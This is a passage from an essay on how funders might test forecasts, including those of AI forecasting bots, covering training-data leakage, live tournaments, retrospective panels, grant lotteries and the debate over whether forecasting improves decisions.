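| Model | Questions from late 2024 | Later questions | Change |
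|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered most or all of late 2024 | 0.136 | 0.23 | 0.094 |
| GPT-5.1, whose training ended in September 2024 | 0.204 | 0.21 | 0.006 |

If both models would normally have lost accuracy at the same rate, leakage improved DeepSeek's score by about 0.09, a large effect. That assumption is doubtful, because the models come from different companies and DeepSeek's model had also learned more background about late 2024. But a forecaster in January 2023 would have had neither the answers nor that background, so knowing either makes the retrospective test too easy.

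Even slight leakage of outcomes into a model's training data can make its forecasts look much more accurate than they should. Suppose a model would give an event a 40% chance without leakage, and the event happens. The squared error is 0.36. If a faint trace of the outcome in the training data moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.09. According to Zhang and Stadie, the effect is largest for surprising events that received a lot of coverage. In research, these would include famous breakthroughs, which a tester might otherwise think were the best test of foresight.

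A model can have suspicious scores without having a serious problem. Zhang and Stadie applied their methods to leading models and found no significant leakage, at the cutoffs they tested, in five that looked contaminated on the usual check. They could have missed small effects, but a retrospective test with a good comparison model can still be informative.

Benchmarks for research forecasting usually hide later papers from the model. Tian and colleagues also turned off web access and searched commercial models' answers for explicit signs of later knowledge. That search would catch a model that named a later paper, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that it could miss a model whose training on later papers had only improved its guesses. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), whose benchmark asks systems to predict the next few months' papers on 52 topics,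 acknowledges that restricting the input to old papers doesn't show that the model never saw the new ones.

Stated training cutoffs aren't fully reliable, so Paleka and colleagues suggest using questions that resolve at least a few months after a model's cutoff. Using questions that resolve after the model's release is safer still, as long as the developer doesn't later update the model or its instructions. But a funder that waits for such questions to resolve might as well collect the forecasts before the answers exist.

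### Testing on live questions

In a live test, forecasters answer questions that nobody can yet answer with certainty, so the outcomes can't leak. Metaculus has run several such tests comparing AI forecasting programs (bots) with professional forecasters chosen for their record. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It also chose a team of bots by their performance on the other questions, so that a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the shared ones.

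The bot team's average score against the professionals was −1.25, where zero would mean equal performance. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been better. The bots had clearly lost in the second quarter of 2025, when they scored −20.03. The professionals still did better on 64% of the questions in 2026, but many of the bots' wins were larger. Nine of the ten professionals outranked every individual bot.

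Live testing led to a more cautious view of AI forecasting than some retrospective studies did. Several 2024 papers suggested that language models could already rival human forecasters, but professionals clearly won three of Metaculus's four earlier tournaments. Leakage may explain only part of the disagreement, because the studies also used different questions and human forecasters. The 2026 result is good evidence of real improvement because the bots could not have remembered the answers.

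This evidence is less useful for research funding because the questions resolved within a few months and covered topics such as Tesla's deliveries and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing. Someone who does well on these may know little about which safety methods will work in 2030. A funder could write short-term questions about its own grants, such as whether a team will release its code by June or whether another laboratory will reproduce a result within a year. With 50 grants and four questions on each, it would have 200 scored forecasts within a year or so. It could then check whether the people who did well on these questions also do well on questions that take longer to resolve.

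### Judging value years later

Short questions can't show whether a project was worth funding. *Potentially great ways forecasting can improve the longterm* takes the idea, described earlier, of forecasting a later panel's ratings and applies it to grants. Before paying for a project, a funder might ask for the probability that a panel in 2031 will rate it at least 7 out of 10.

The panel should not know the forecasts or the grantmakers' original scores. If its members knew that forecasters had given a project a 90% chance, they might look harder for its merits, and the forecast would seem accurate because it had influenced the verdict. Panel members will still recognise well-known work, but blinding removes the most direct way a forecast could affect their judgment.

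Panels are also noisy. The average scores given by the two NeurIPS committees described earlier had a correlation of only 0.59. If retrospective panels were equally noisy and their errors were independent, even a perfect forecast of the average verdict of many panels would have a correlation of only about 0.77 (the square root of 0.59) with the verdict of one panel. A funder should therefore appoint at least two panels and judge forecasters by how close they come to this ceiling. Panels in 2031 should be more consistent than reviewers of new papers because they will have more evidence about each project, but only a test with two panels would show by how much.

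Unpublished results can also make accurate forecasts look wrong. Suppose 100 questions ask whether a company will find a certain flaw in its models, and the true chance is 50% for each. If companies find the flaw in 50 cases but keep ten of them secret, only 40 questions will resolve to yes, and a forecaster who correctly said 50% will appear to have overestimated the chances. The funder can instead ask forecasters what companies will publish, which is easy to check, but those forecasts will depend on whether companies disclose the flaw as well as whether they find it. Or the funder can have an auditor with confidential access resolve the original questions.

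### Results from work that nobody funded

A funder that uses its forecasts to choose projects will see what happened to the ones it supported, but not what the rejected ones would have achieved. It therefore can't discover that an area it neglected would have succeeded. Growth forecasts largely avoid this problem because the database covers areas regardless of who paid for the work.

A funder can use conditional questions to get forecasts for proposals it hasn't yet decided to fund. It might ask how likely a project is to earn a rating of 7 if it receives $1 million, and cancel the question if the project doesn't get the money. Forecasters can then evaluate every proposal, but the funder can score only the forecasts for funded ones. The forecasts can also be misleading. Suppose forecasters expect the funder to visit each team and support only the strong ones. They might give a project a 60%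 chance of success if funded, because funding would suggest that the visit had gone well. If the funder committed the money without a visit, the chance might be only 40%.

Forecasts can change the outcomes they predict. If a respected group predicts that research on control will grow, funders may move money into it and make the prediction come true. A warning that an area will become crowded could keep funders away and make the prediction false. To measure forecasters' accuracy without this influence, a funder can keep some forecasts sealed until it has made its grants, though this delays any benefit from using them.

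Random allocation deals with all of these problems, but only for the proposals entered in the draw. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, accepts the best 20, rejects the weakest 40, and draws lots to fund half of the remaining 40. Neither the forecasts nor a site visit can affect the draw, so the 20 it selects are a random sample of the middle group. Their results show how good the conditional forecasts for that group were. Some of the 20 that lost the draw will find other money or go ahead in a smaller form. If the funder follows them too, the difference between the two groups' results shows what its grants added.

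Evidence from peer review suggests that such a lottery would make funding decisions only slightly worse, if at all. The two NeurIPS committees disagreed so often that luck probably already plays a large part in borderline decisions. A lottery makes the role of luck explicit and lets the funder learn from the results.

The funder would learn very little from one round, though. If 50% of the funded projects and 30% of the others succeeded, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to 50. After ten similar rounds, the interval would shrink to roughly 11 to 29. The results would also apply only to middling proposals. To learn about areas that forecasters rate poorly, a funder would have to spend a small part of its budget on a random selection of them and accept that most will probably fail.

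### Does forecasting improve decisions?

Forecasts can be accurate without changing what anyone does. The 2026 forum post *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* argues that this has mostly been the case. Its author, once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, estimates that effective altruists have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. The author expects that much money to produce results as visible as those of charities that distribute malaria nets or get hens out of cages, but finds hardly any forecasts that led to demonstrably better decisions. The author suspects that forecasting keeps its funding because it is an enjoyable game that feels productive.

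*Why forecasting fails decision makers* supports part of this from experience in government. Its author asked dozens of policy officials about forecasting reports, and most laughed and said they had no time for them. But the author also says that the Bank of England and a team that trains British officials wanted workshops, which never got funding. In this account, forecasting fails partly because funders pay for forecasts without helping anyone use them.

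The head of the Forecasting Research Institute, who declared an interest, replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that much of the institute's influence on companies and governments is confidential. In one public example, participants in a tournament on existential risk expected AI systems to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, which partly inspired Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better benchmarks. The institute's head argues that the fair comparison is with think tanks, whose effects are also hard to trace, and that decision-makers benefit most from conditional forecasts, such as how far a safeguard would reduce a risk. The head also concedes that the impact of forecasting has fallen well short of what they hoped for, and that experts and skilled forecasters have often underestimated AI progress.

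Other commenters were not satisfied. One pointed out that influencing a decision doesn't necessarily improve it. Another thought the institute's advice might have made companies' safety policies worse, because skilled forecasters in the existential-risk tournament had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at less than 1%. Scoring the forecasts can't settle that dispute in time to be useful. A defender of forecasting replied that every grant already relies on an unstated forecast that the project will achieve something, and that writing this forecast down lets others challenge it.

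The criticism is strongest against platforms and tournaments that aren't connected to any decision. It is weaker against a funder who records a few probabilities for each grant, which costs little. If a funder with $20 million a year spends $200,000 on forecasting, its remaining grants need to become only about 1% more valuable to cover the cost. But they won't improve if no forecast could change a decision. For example, a funder who would support a project at any chance of success above 20% gains nothing from learning whether the chance is 40% or 60%.

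A funder could directly measure whether forecasts improve its grants. One commenter, who is connected with a platform for forecasting social-science results, knew of no randomised trials of how forecasts affect decisions and was working on one. In such a trial, a safety funder would collect forecasts for all its borderline proposals but show them to grantmakers for only a random half. Some years later, a panel that didn't know which forecasts had been shown would rate the funded projects. If the grants made with forecasts were no better after several rounds, the funder could stop paying for forecasts.
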